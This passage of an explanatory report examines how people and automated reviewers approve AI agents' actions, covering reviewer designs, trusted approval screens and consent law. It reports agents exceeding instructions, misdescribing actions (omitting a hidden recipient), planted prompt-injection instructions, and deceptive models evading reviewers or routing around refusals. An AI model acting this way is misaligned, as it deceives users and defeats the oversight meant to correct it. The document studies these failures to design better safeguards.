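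The experiment measured time and preference and doesn't show that scheduled checks catch more harm. Each participant did seven short tasks, six of which contained a mistake, so they had no chance to get used to an agent that was nearly always right. Zhou and colleagues compared the scheduler only with a final check, not with approval of every step.

A scheduler based only on time is poorly suited to actions that nobody can undo. It might let an agent send an email without asking, because the agent usually gets emails right and a check would slow it down. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. An approval system could use their scheduler for ordinary mistakes and fixed rules for payments, deletions and messages to other people.

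### Seeing only what the agent chose

Supervising an agent can also narrow what people notice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people 16 tasks on imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. Each person did half the tasks alone. For the other half, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the task, and could stop it if they objected.

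In ten of the 16 tasks, supervised agents avoided the dark patterns more often than people working alone. They did so equally often in four and less often in two. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of 16, which seems to count the ties. The gains were large for preselected options, where the share avoiding the trap rose from 33% to 80%, and for trick questions, from 45% to 82%. Only about 11 people did each task under each condition, so the individual figures are rough.

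The agent accounts for part of this result. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervision worked least well on those same five, which between 25% and 82% of participants avoided, depending on the pattern.

Supervisors also noticed less of what was on the page. People reported no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues call this *attentional tunneling*, meaning that people concentrated on the item the agent had picked and overlooked the alternatives. One participant said that the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then returned to the site and realized the bags might be too small.

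An approval screen can have the same effect even if it appears only once. It presents the action the agent has chosen, so the user considers that action and may never think about alternatives. Asking less often would not fix this problem, because it comes from what the agent shows the user.

### Letting a second model answer the prompts

Companies have started using automated reviewers for repetitive approvals because software doesn't get bored. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan. OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, Auto-review, in April.

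The two reviewers read different things, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explain.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The tool call | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Results returned by tools | No | Yes, where relevant |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
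| Actions it doesn't review | Reading files, and edits inside the project folder | Anything allowed inside the sandbox |

Anthropic removes the agent's text, including its descriptions of tool calls, from what the reviewer reads, because a model can write persuasive excuses for its actions. An agent might claim that the user had already agreed to a deletion, and a reviewer that never reads this claim can't be misled by it. When Anthropic tried giving the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on a set of actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions.

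A reviewer that can't see tool results lacks context. If a user asks Claude to cancel "my job" and Claude sends a command to cancel a job called abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude looked up that name or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer can read the results and occasionally look up more information itself, but the agent's account of its work can influence the reviewer.

Nobody has compared the two designs with everything else held constant. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against attempts to manipulate the agent through content it read. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. But without a reviewer, the success rates were 0.09% for the latest Claude models and 19% for Codex. Most of the difference therefore came from the underlying models,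 and the test can't show which reviewer reads the right things.

### What automated reviewers miss

In Anthropic's tests, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. Some of these cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch some dangerous actions.

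In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer might accept this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change that was worth its side effects. In auto mode, nobody asks the user, who could say immediately whether they had agreed.

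OpenAI's reviewer has a similar record. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. They warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't look.

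In the earlier example with 10 harmful actions among 1,000, a reviewer with Anthropic's 17% miss rate would stop about 8 of them, far more than the average of 0.5 that a tired user would stop. It would also wrongly block about 4 harmless actions. But Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it is meant mainly for people who would otherwise turn off the prompts.

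Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode, but less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Another model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may do so because their work is riskier, which would raise the manual-approval figure whatever the reviewer did.

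Adding a tired person after the automated reviewer probably wouldn't help much. In the planted-command study, testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, or about 5%. A person can help more by answering questions that depend on facts the model doesn't have.

### What the user no longer sees

Automated review removes almost all of the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, the automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests for approval and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

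With so few requests, the user could take the time to read each one carefully, but nobody has measured how well people judge a request that comes once in thousands of actions. They might pay more attention because a request is unusual, but they might also have lost track of the work by then and have little idea what the agent is asking about.

The user also loses information when, as in the four cases, a request never reaches them. A refused action can show that the agent has misunderstood the task, and a user who saw the refusal might correct the misunderstanding or stop the job. Even people who refuse requests themselves can lose track of what the agent is doing. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

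Both products stop an agent after repeated refusals. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's Codex ends the current turn after three in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user who disagrees with a refusal can open a list of recent ones and approve a single action for one retry, though the reviewer may still refuse it. This approval doesn't create a standing permission for similar actions.

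An automated reviewer can't take some facts into account because only the user knows them. The user who wanted more disk space might remember that an auditor had asked for last spring's accounts. The reviewer would have only the request for space and the command to delete 38 backups. It might still block the command as irreversible. But if it judged that the user had agreed to the deletion, nothing would remind the user about the auditor.

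Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. To do that in Claude Code, users have to switch to manual approval before the agent reaches the risky step, so they need to know the step is coming.

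## Drawing the screen from the action instead of the agent's text

When a request does reach a person, the host can show what it will do without relying on the agent's explanation. The tool call already contains the recipient, the file and the amount, so code the agent can't influence can put them on the screen. This trusted rendering protects a user whose agent leaves out the partners' list. To protect a user whose email changes after approval, the host also needs *effect binding*, which makes an approval valid only for the exact action on the screen.

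### From the tool call to the approved action

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that does both. Its central part is a gateway, a program on a separate machine that every consequential action has to pass through. For the email to Dana, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends its tool call to the gateway, whose rules require approval for this email.
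2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form. It puts email addresses in lower case, replaces shortened file paths with full ones, and refuses any argument that the mail tool doesn't recognize.
3. It stores this form and computes a *digest* of it, a short string that serves as a fingerprint.
4. It draws the approval screen from the stored form and shows it on the user's phone. The agent receives only a reference number.
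5. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest with a passkey, a secret key held on the phone.
6. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and sends the stored email.

If Δ is the standard form of the approved action, the digest is

*h* = SHA-256(Δ),

where SHA-256 is a widely used function that turns any text into 256 bits. The approval covers another action Δ′ only if SHA-256(Δ′) = *h*. Adding one recipient produces a completely different digest, so the gateway would refuse the new email. The standard form prevents needless refusals. Without it, `Dana@example.com` and `dana@example.com` would have different digests, and the user might have to approve the same email twice.

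A user can approve an action by mistake even when the approval is bound to that exact action. Kodathala and colleagues analyzed ASU with Tamarin, a program that proves or refutes statements about security protocols. Under their assumptions, Tamarin proved that ASU runs only actions the user has approved. One assumption was that the user decides from the trusted part of the screen. When they removed that assumption, Tamarin found a counterexample in which the agent describes a payment of 500 to a stranger as "send 5 to alice" and the user believes it. The phone signs the digest of the real payment, and the gateway makes that payment.

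Many products don't bind approvals this tightly. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks for building agents and could measure binding in eight. Three passed, one partly passed, and in the other four the action could still be changed after approval. Wang and colleagues found that some systems, including ChatGPT Actions, attach an approval to the general tool rather than the literal command.

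Binding doesn't have to delay the agent's other work. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a business system that saves the complete call when approval is needed, lets the agent work on other tasks, and later resumes from the saved copy. This would help users who come back after hours to find that a job stopped at its first question.

### Digital signatures and bank payments

Designers of digital signatures faced this problem long before AI agents. A signature covers a string of bits that nobody can read, so the signer depends on software to display the document. The principle that the display must match the signed content is called "what you see is what you sign". Some online services send the signer's device only a digest of the document, a practice called blind signing. The resulting signature is tied to the document even though the signer may never have seen it.

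Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the "what you see is what you sign" principle "intrinsically wrong", because a signer sees only one possible representation of the bits. They propose the weaker requirement that what the signer saw and what anyone later sees when checking the signature must have the same meaning. Scheibelhofer, in *What You See Is What You Sign*, protects the display itself with signed stylesheets, the files that control how a document looks. An approval screen needs similar protection, because its user is trusting whoever wrote the code that chooses the labels, the order and what to shorten.

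European payment rules apply the same principle. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 EU regulation, covers the codes that customers use to confirm certain electronic payments. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both, so changing either one invalidates it. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's display from tampering. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex (2018) gives the higher risk of fraud in remote payments as the reason for this *dynamic linking*.

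For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. A question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA) asked how a bank could do this for a file with thousands of account numbers. An agent that wants to email 3,000 customers raises a similar problem. One digest can cover all 3,000 addresses, but nobody will read them.

Some of the best evidence on how people respond to accurate displays also comes from bank customers. In one common scheme, the bank sends a text message with the details of the payment it has received and a code to confirm it. If malicious software on the customer's computer has altered the payment, the message shows the altered version. Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010) report in *Display Security for Online Transactions* that in their earlier experiment, 21% of such attacks succeeded even when half the digits of the account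 number had changed, and 61% succeeded when only one digit in eight had changed.

Account numbers are harder to check than names, so people would probably do better checking an email to Dana. But these customers had an accurate message and only two things to compare, and many still approved the wrong payment. Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016) suggest one reason in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, which is that people see what they expect to see.

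Alhanahnah and Chadwick also distinguish two kinds of bank device. One displays the payment and has a button to accept it, so a careless customer accepts the wrong payment. With the other, which many German banks use, the customer retypes some of the details. The device computes a code from what the customer typed, and the bank rejects the payment if the code doesn't match, so carelessness stops the payment.

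An agent's host could use this method for its most serious requests by asking the user to type the recipients before it shows them. If the user typed only Dana's address but the tool call included another recipient, the host would hold the email. Most users wouldn't tolerate this dozens of times a day, but it might suit a large payment or a confidential file.

### Fifteen models and two views of an email

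Kodathala and colleagues ran the main test of trusted rendering for agents in October 2026. Language models and simple programs stood in for human approvers, so the results don't show how often a person would catch a bad request.

In the clearest example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent prepares the email but adds a blind copy to another address. Its description correctly lists the boss's address, the file and the subject line but omits the blind copy. The trusted screen shows both recipients in its title and the number of recipients on a separate line. The agent's description appears at the bottom, in a box marked as untrusted.

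Fifteen language models from nine companies judged the email in both views. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when they saw the trusted screen. One model explained its approval by saying "The action matches the user's request exactly", which was true of the action in the description.

The full test had 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them.

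| | Agent's description only | Trusted screen |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Range across models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless requests refused, all models | 0% | 16% |

The models caught some harmful requests from the description alone, for instance when it included a suspicious web address. But one harmful request and one harmless request had identical descriptions, so no reviewer who saw only the descriptions could have told them apart. With the trusted screen, the models did worst when a changed detail looked plausible.

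The models refused 16% of harmless requests, which would be a serious problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 10 harmful ones, catching nearly all 10 would mean about 158 needless refusals. But most of the refusals came from an artifact of the test. The researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages, and only the trusted screen displayed that text. Some models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of a report, and this was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without them, the rate would be about 2%, or 20 needless refusals in the example.

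The placeholder can't explain the improvement in catching harmful requests. Even if every refusal that mentioned the placeholder were counted as a miss, the catch rate for harmful requests with the trusted screen would still be 92%. A greater weakness is that ASU's designers also wrote the 34 requests. Only 11 of these were harmless, too few to estimate how often a trusted screen would hold up legitimate work.

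People seem to benefit less than models do. When Hossain and colleagues added the exact arguments to a conventional prompt, their volunteers' unsafe approval rate fell from 55.0% to 43.3%. This is the closest human result, and it is far from the models' 98%. The comparison isn't fair, though, because two-thirds of the violations in the study depended on earlier steps, which the arguments of one call can't show.

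### When the approver believes the agent

A trusted screen helps only if the approver uses it. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 609 pairs of a user's task and a planted instruction from AgentDojo, an agent security benchmark. The agent asked for approval to carry out the planted instruction but described the action the user wanted.

A simulated approver that saw only the agent's description let the harmful action through in 54% of cases. With the trusted screen, an approver that compared every detail with the user's task let it through in 3% of cases, and in all of them the system hadn't asked permission for the action. This approver is better than any person, so a person would let through at least 3% of the harmful actions.

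The researchers then simulated an approver that believes the agent's text whenever the screen includes it. With the trusted screen, this approver let the harmful action through in 54% of cases, the same rate as before, because the agent's explanation was still in its box at the bottom. When the researchers removed the box, the rate fell to 5%.

For each of the 15 language models, however, removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions, so the models evidently relied on the trusted part of the screen when they had it. Developers who use an automated reviewer may therefore be able to leave the explanation in.

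Human approvers probably fall between the two. In the experiments on headlines and on answers extracted from science articles, AI-written explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. But those people had no trusted account of the facts alongside the explanation, and an approval screen could provide one.

Showing only part of the action can also hide what makes it harmful. Kodathala and colleagues tried a screen that gave only the payee and the amount, like a bank confirmation. A simulated approver that sometimes misses details let through 20% of harmful actions with this screen, compared with 6% with the full screen. Those two fields may be enough for a bank transfer, but an email to the right person can still have the wrong contents.

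### Measures that helped less

The phone added no measurable protection in these experiments, because nobody tampered with the computer's display. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a version that drew the same trusted screen on the agent's own computer instead of on the phone. The results matched in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo test, and the three differences were unrelated to the phone. The phone is still useful if someone has taken over the computer, and its signature lets an outsider check later what the user's device approved.

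Even then, an attacker can compromise the phone. Alhanahnah and Chadwick describe a 2012 theft of more than €36 million from 30,000 bank customers whose computers and phones had both been infected.

Repeated requests were also a problem. When the system had no limits, an agent that kept sending requests always got one through. ASU allows one waiting request per session and locks an agent out after three refusals, yet the simulated approver still gave in 45% to 60% of the time. Limits give the approver fewer chances to make a mistake, but the approver can still make one even when the screen is accurate.

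Standing permissions had mixed effects, and they explain the three comparisons in which the phone version differed. ASU's "allow similar" option fixes the recipients, accounts and files and allows only limited changes to the amount or free text. In one scenario, an agent tried to use an earlier approval for a new recipient. When the approver read the screen but sometimes missed details, offering the option cut the agent's success rate from 20% to zero. The rate rose from 30% to 70% with an approver that approves three requests in ten without reading them, because approving a standing permission without reading it also approves later uses.

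### The same idea for browsers and purchases

A browser agent often acts by clicking a button on a web page, not by making a tool call with a field for the recipient. Whoever made the page chose both the button's label and its effect. A button marked "Save draft" might submit a payment, and an approval prompt that repeated the label would mislead the user.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, build the approval screen from the form that the click would submit. Their code reads the destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form and displays them in the browser's own frame, where the web page can't draw. It makes "Deny" the most prominent button. When the form is submitted, the code compares the recipient and amount with the ones the user approved and stops the action if either has changed.

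The card also compares the action with the user's typed instructions. It shows a warning if the user never mentioned an outside recipient or the amount, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something. This matching is approximate. A user who writes "pay my landlord" hasn't typed the landlord's account number, so a legitimate payment could trigger the warning.

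Irshad and colleagues tested the card in 24 scenarios with five models.

| Approval step | Harmful actions that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The approver behind the zero was a program that refused every action that carried a warning, so the result shows that the card's rules worked on these scenarios, but not that a person would heed the warning. In the HAT-Lab experiment, people noticed nothing unusual in three-quarters of the cases where an alert interrupted them. The 72% also depends partly on the simulation, because the program that saw the ordinary prompt objected only if the label contained an alarming word that wasn't in the task. The comparison is most useful for showing that an ordinary prompt can leave even a diligent approver with nothing to object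 to.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) requires trusted rendering for purchases by agents. The user approves them on a *trusted surface*, which AP2's glossary defines as a "secure, non-agentic interface". The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary code to handle everything that goes into or out of this surface and doesn't allow a language model to do any of its processing.

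The shopping agent still assembles the content the surface displays. To limit what the agent can change, the merchant signs the checkout, and the user's approval contains a digest of it. Before completing the sale, the merchant checks that the digest matches the checkout, so an approval for one checkout won't work for another. But the trusted surface can display only the purchase the agent chose. If the agent passed over a cheaper flight, the user will see an accurate price for the more expensive one but won't see the cheaper option.

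AP2 also has a mode for purchases when the user is away. The user approves limits in advance, such as a flight to Denver for under $400, and the agent later signs the purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against the limits, but the user doesn't see it first. Because the agent also drafts the limits, this mode resembles the standing permissions that Codex proposes. The specification recommends that such permissions expire as soon as the task allows.

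When Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2, it rejected every mismatched payment they tried. But the sample approval screen displays a name the merchant chose, while the approval is tied to a separate identifier, so two different payees could look the same to the user. This was only sample code, and the specification already calls for a trusted surface, but developers often copy samples.

### Accurate screens that people can't use

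Drawing the screen from the tool call guarantees that the two match, but the user may still not understand the call. A trusted screen for `python3 setup.py` would display that command without showing what the script does. ASU adds a warning when a command contains a program written on the spot, but the warning doesn't explain what the program does. For file changes, a list of effects like the one in YoloFS is more informative.

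If an agent wants to send a 3,000-word message, a screen that shows every word will make the recipient easy to miss, and one that shows only the first few lines may hide the sentence that matters. ASU shortens long values, marks them as shortened, and lets the user expand them. This is sensible, but it again puts information behind a click that people often don't make.

Fixed screens also take work to build. In ASU, somebody has to list each tool's arguments and mark which are recipients, amounts or files. A tool without such a list always triggers a request, with a notice on the screen. A company with a dozen internal tools can manage this more easily than a person who adds a new connector every week. An incorrect list would make the trusted code draw a misleading screen.

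A list of an action's arguments is the wrong format for some decisions. Someone choosing a seat wants a map of the plane, and someone reviewing a contract wants to see the changes in place. Developers use generated interfaces because no fixed template suits all these decisions.

An accurate screen for a single call also can't reveal harm that depends on earlier steps, such as the raw invoice rows in `report.csv`.

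### A fixed core with the agent's text beside it

A workable compromise is to let trusted code draw the facts and the controls, and to let the agent add a clearly marked explanation. For the email to Dana, the screen might look like this:

```
SEND EMAIL TO 2 ADDRESSES

To:          dana@example.com
Copy to:     partners-list@example.com  (first time)
Subject:     Q3 report
Attachment:  Q3_report_full.xlsx

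[ Don't send ]     [ Send to both ]

Written by the agent, not checked:
"Sends Dana the third-quarter report."
```

Everything above the last two lines comes from the host, including the button labels, the default and the note that the agent has never written to this list before. The agent can't leave out the second address or make one button larger. Its explanation comes after the buttons, so the user reads the facts first.

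The screen should include the agent's text because it may contain facts that aren't in the tool call, such as that the agent guessed between two versions of a contract. Kodathala and colleagues recommend keeping the text in a collapsed box if the screen includes it at all. This works well for a payment, where the user mostly needs to check the payee and amount, but less well for a command that is hard to understand, because many users would open the box every time.

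Generated interfaces can fit the same arrangement if the host separates choosing from committing. An agent could build a page that compares flights, using any helpful maps and charts. Clicking "Book" on that page would only create a tool call, and the host would then draw its own screen showing the flight, the passenger and the total price. MCP Apps already lets hosts require approval at this point. This protection adds an extra click, so a host should probably reserve it for actions with real consequences.

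The fixed screen also has to appear somewhere the agent can't draw, because generated components in A2UI look like the application's own controls. Irshad and colleagues use the browser's frame for this reason, and ASU uses a page on the user's phone.

Nobody has tested whether people discount text marked "Written by the agent, not checked". Discounting it means setting aside the sentence on the screen that is easiest to read. For the email, they could do that and still decide well from the two addresses. For a long shell command they can't read, the agent's sentence may be all they have to go on, despite the label.

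## What the law requires of consent screens and human oversight

If an approval screen omits a fact that would have changed the user's answer, whether anyone has broken the law depends mostly on what the user approved. European and American rules set detailed conditions for consent to share personal data or start a subscription, but few rules cover approval to delete backups.

### Consent to share personal data

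The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, given through a statement or a clear action. A company that relies on consent must be able to prove it and must make it as easy to withdraw as to give.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this definition to a pre-ticked box in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment. Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry page had a box, already ticked, allowing advertising cookies. The court held that leaving the tick in place was not consent, because nobody could tell whether a visitor had read the text beside it. The cookie-notice experiments support this reasoning, since almost nobody ticked the boxes when they started empty. The court also held that the site must tell visitors how long the cookies last and whether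 third parties can use them, so a request that hides a second recipient would be a legal problem even without a pre-ticked box.

In the 2020 case *Orange România*, a phone company's customers signed contracts with a box already ticked to say that the company could keep copies of their identity documents. The court held that a signature doesn't prove consent if the company ticked the box beforehand. It also objected to making customers who refused fill in an extra form. An agent does much the same thing as the company when it fills in a data-sharing form and then asks the user to approve the whole form. But Orange's sales staff worked for the company that wanted the data, while an agent may be working for the user. It is unsettled whether a tick by the user's own software counts as the user's.

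The GDPR's definition of consent matters only when a company relies on consent to use personal data, because the regulation also allows other grounds, such as needing the data to perform a contract. A user can consent only for themselves, so approving an email that contains colleagues' salaries does not give the colleagues' consent.

Under the privacy laws of several American states, including California, Colorado and Connecticut, agreement obtained through dark patterns does not count as consent. California's statute defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The state's regulations add that an interface can be a dark pattern whatever the business intended, and that refusing must not take more effort than agreeing. In 2025, Honda's American arm agreed to pay California's privacy agency $632,500,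 partly because its cookie tool required two steps to refuse cookies and one to accept them.

A test based on effect suits a screen that no person designed. The California statute refers to an interface "designed or manipulated" with that effect, so a company could argue that a screen a model generated once wasn't designed. That argument looks weak, because the company chose to let the model write the screen. These definitions apply only to consent under privacy law.

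### Deceptive interfaces and missing facts

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies only to online platforms, which are services such as marketplaces and social networks that store users' content and spread it to the public, and small companies are mostly exempt. A coding agent in a terminal is not an online platform, so Article 25 does not apply to it even if its approval screen is misleading. The article also excludes any practice that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this gap as deliberate.

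The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is therefore more important for agents than the newer law. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, describes it as a "general safety net" that covers every type of trader, including those outside the EU who sell to consumers inside it. The directive bans traders from leaving out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change the consumer's decision about a transaction.

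The company can be liable for a misleading screen even if it appeared only once. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave one customer the wrong end date for his contract, and he ended up paying for service he didn't want. The Court of Justice held that a single mistake affecting a single consumer can be a misleading practice, even if it was unintentional. If an agent writes a different description for every user, its mistakes will be of this kind.

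However, the directive protects only consumers, not employees who approve a bad command at work. It also covers only decisions about transactions, such as whether to buy, pay for or keep a product, and a user's decision to delete their own files at an agent's suggestion fits that description poorly.

### Manipulation and oversight in the AI Act

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act seem to apply. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques materially distort a person's behavior, appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

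The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so the company need not have intended to manipulate anyone. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply to a model. In non-binding guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission reads it broadly enough to include a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or learned to game human feedback. If courts agree, the reward for approval described earlier could bring an agent within the ban, though an ordinary error in a summary probably wouldn't. The requirement of significant harm also excludes most small charges and minor disclosures.

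Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of a possible tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. This is the closest any enacted European statute comes to naming habituation as a design problem. A provider whose oversight consisted of a person clicking through hundreds of identical prompts would have trouble showing that it was effective.

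But Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of certain regulated products. It normally doesn't cover an agent that sorts a user's email or books flights. The duties also haven't started. Under the 2026 amendment, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists the revised timetable among the main developments of the third quarter.

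### Subscriptions and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal statute on dark patterns. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. An omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and the FTC doesn't have to prove intent.

In an older case, the FTC alleged that when parents typed a password to approve a purchase in a child's game, Apple didn't tell them that the password also allowed unlimited further purchases for 15 minutes. Apple agreed in 2014 to refund at least $32.5 million. An agent's "always allow" button raises the same question of undisclosed standing permission whenever the screen describes one action and the permission covers many.

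For subscriptions, the FTC has a more specific statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). Anyone who charges consumers online through a subscription that continues until they cancel must:

- disclose all the important terms clearly before collecting billing information
- get the consumer's express informed consent before charging
- provide a simple way to stop the charges

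In 2023, the FTC sued Amazon under both statutes, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made canceling needlessly hard. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled before trial that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. Days later, as the trial was beginning, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion (a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds) without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime. Amazon may no longer label that button "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which is confirmshaming, like "Keep the clutter".

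The settlement binds only Amazon and sets no precedent. The FTC's case also relied on internal messages in which employees discussed the problem, and there may be no such messages when an agent designs the screen. To win civil penalties under ROSCA, the FTC has to show that a company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances imply it knew. When a model wrote the screen, the company's employees may never have seen it, but knowledge becomes easier to show once complaints or the company's own tests have revealed a pattern.

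### A European proposal written for agents

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive and add rules for agents that buy things. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text before the Act can become law, and its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert reactions, cites a timetable under which the Act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

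Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act repeats much of the DSA's wording on deceptive interfaces but applies it to every trader with an online interface. An annex lists ten dark patterns that would always be illegal. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that these include presenting refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option seem like the only one. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission could itself add patterns to the list and, in certain cross-border cases, fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

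Article 26 covers companies that offer consumers software that can conclude contracts on their behalf. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (William Fry, Legal 500, 2026) explains that users would have to choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria they set (such as a price limit), or none, and could change that choice at any time. Whenever the agent asks for confirmation, it would have to show key information before the user commits, including, Dolejš reports, the price and the seller's identity. Unlike existing law, Article 26 would place this duty directly on the agent's provider.

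If the provider earns a commission on a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose it and ask for confirmation, even if the user had chosen full autonomy. William Fry calls this a duty of loyalty. It addresses the deployer's incentive directly, but it would also make commission-funded agents ask for confirmation more often. Users who approve nearly every prompt may not read the disclosure, so the rule might do more good by making commissions inconvenient than by informing users.

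The screen where users first choose how much autonomy to give an agent is another consent screen, and a company could design it to steer their choice. The proposal includes a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new digital rules, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect users of AI agents well. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), from a digital rights group, welcomes the list of banned designs but argues that settings people must manage for themselves could repeat the experience of cookie banners. Her example is addictive features, but the agent settings have the same weakness.

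Article 26 is about contracts. It excludes financial services, and it would not regulate an agent's request to delete files or send a report.

### Whose act the click is

Before deciding who is liable, a court must decide whether the agent's act counts as the user's. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, adopted by every state except New York, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Under the act, an electronic record binds a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary extends this to acts of software the person uses. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made through software, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

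These statutes don't treat the software as an agent in the legal sense. Someone who hires a human agent can sometimes get out of a contract the agent had no authority to make, and can sue an agent who broke a duty of loyalty. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program only as a tool of whoever uses it. So the user may be bound by a contract as if they had made it themselves, with no agent to sue for disloyalty.

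The 1999 Act lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with *another* person's software, if that software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error and the individual acts promptly. A seller's chatbot is clearly another person's software, but an assistant that a technology company runs on the user's behalf is harder to classify.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit overturned an order Amazon had obtained against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity. Legal 500 reports that the court, on the record before it, treated the user who directs the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems under a computer-misuse statute. The ruling doesn't settle who pays when the agent misinforms the user.

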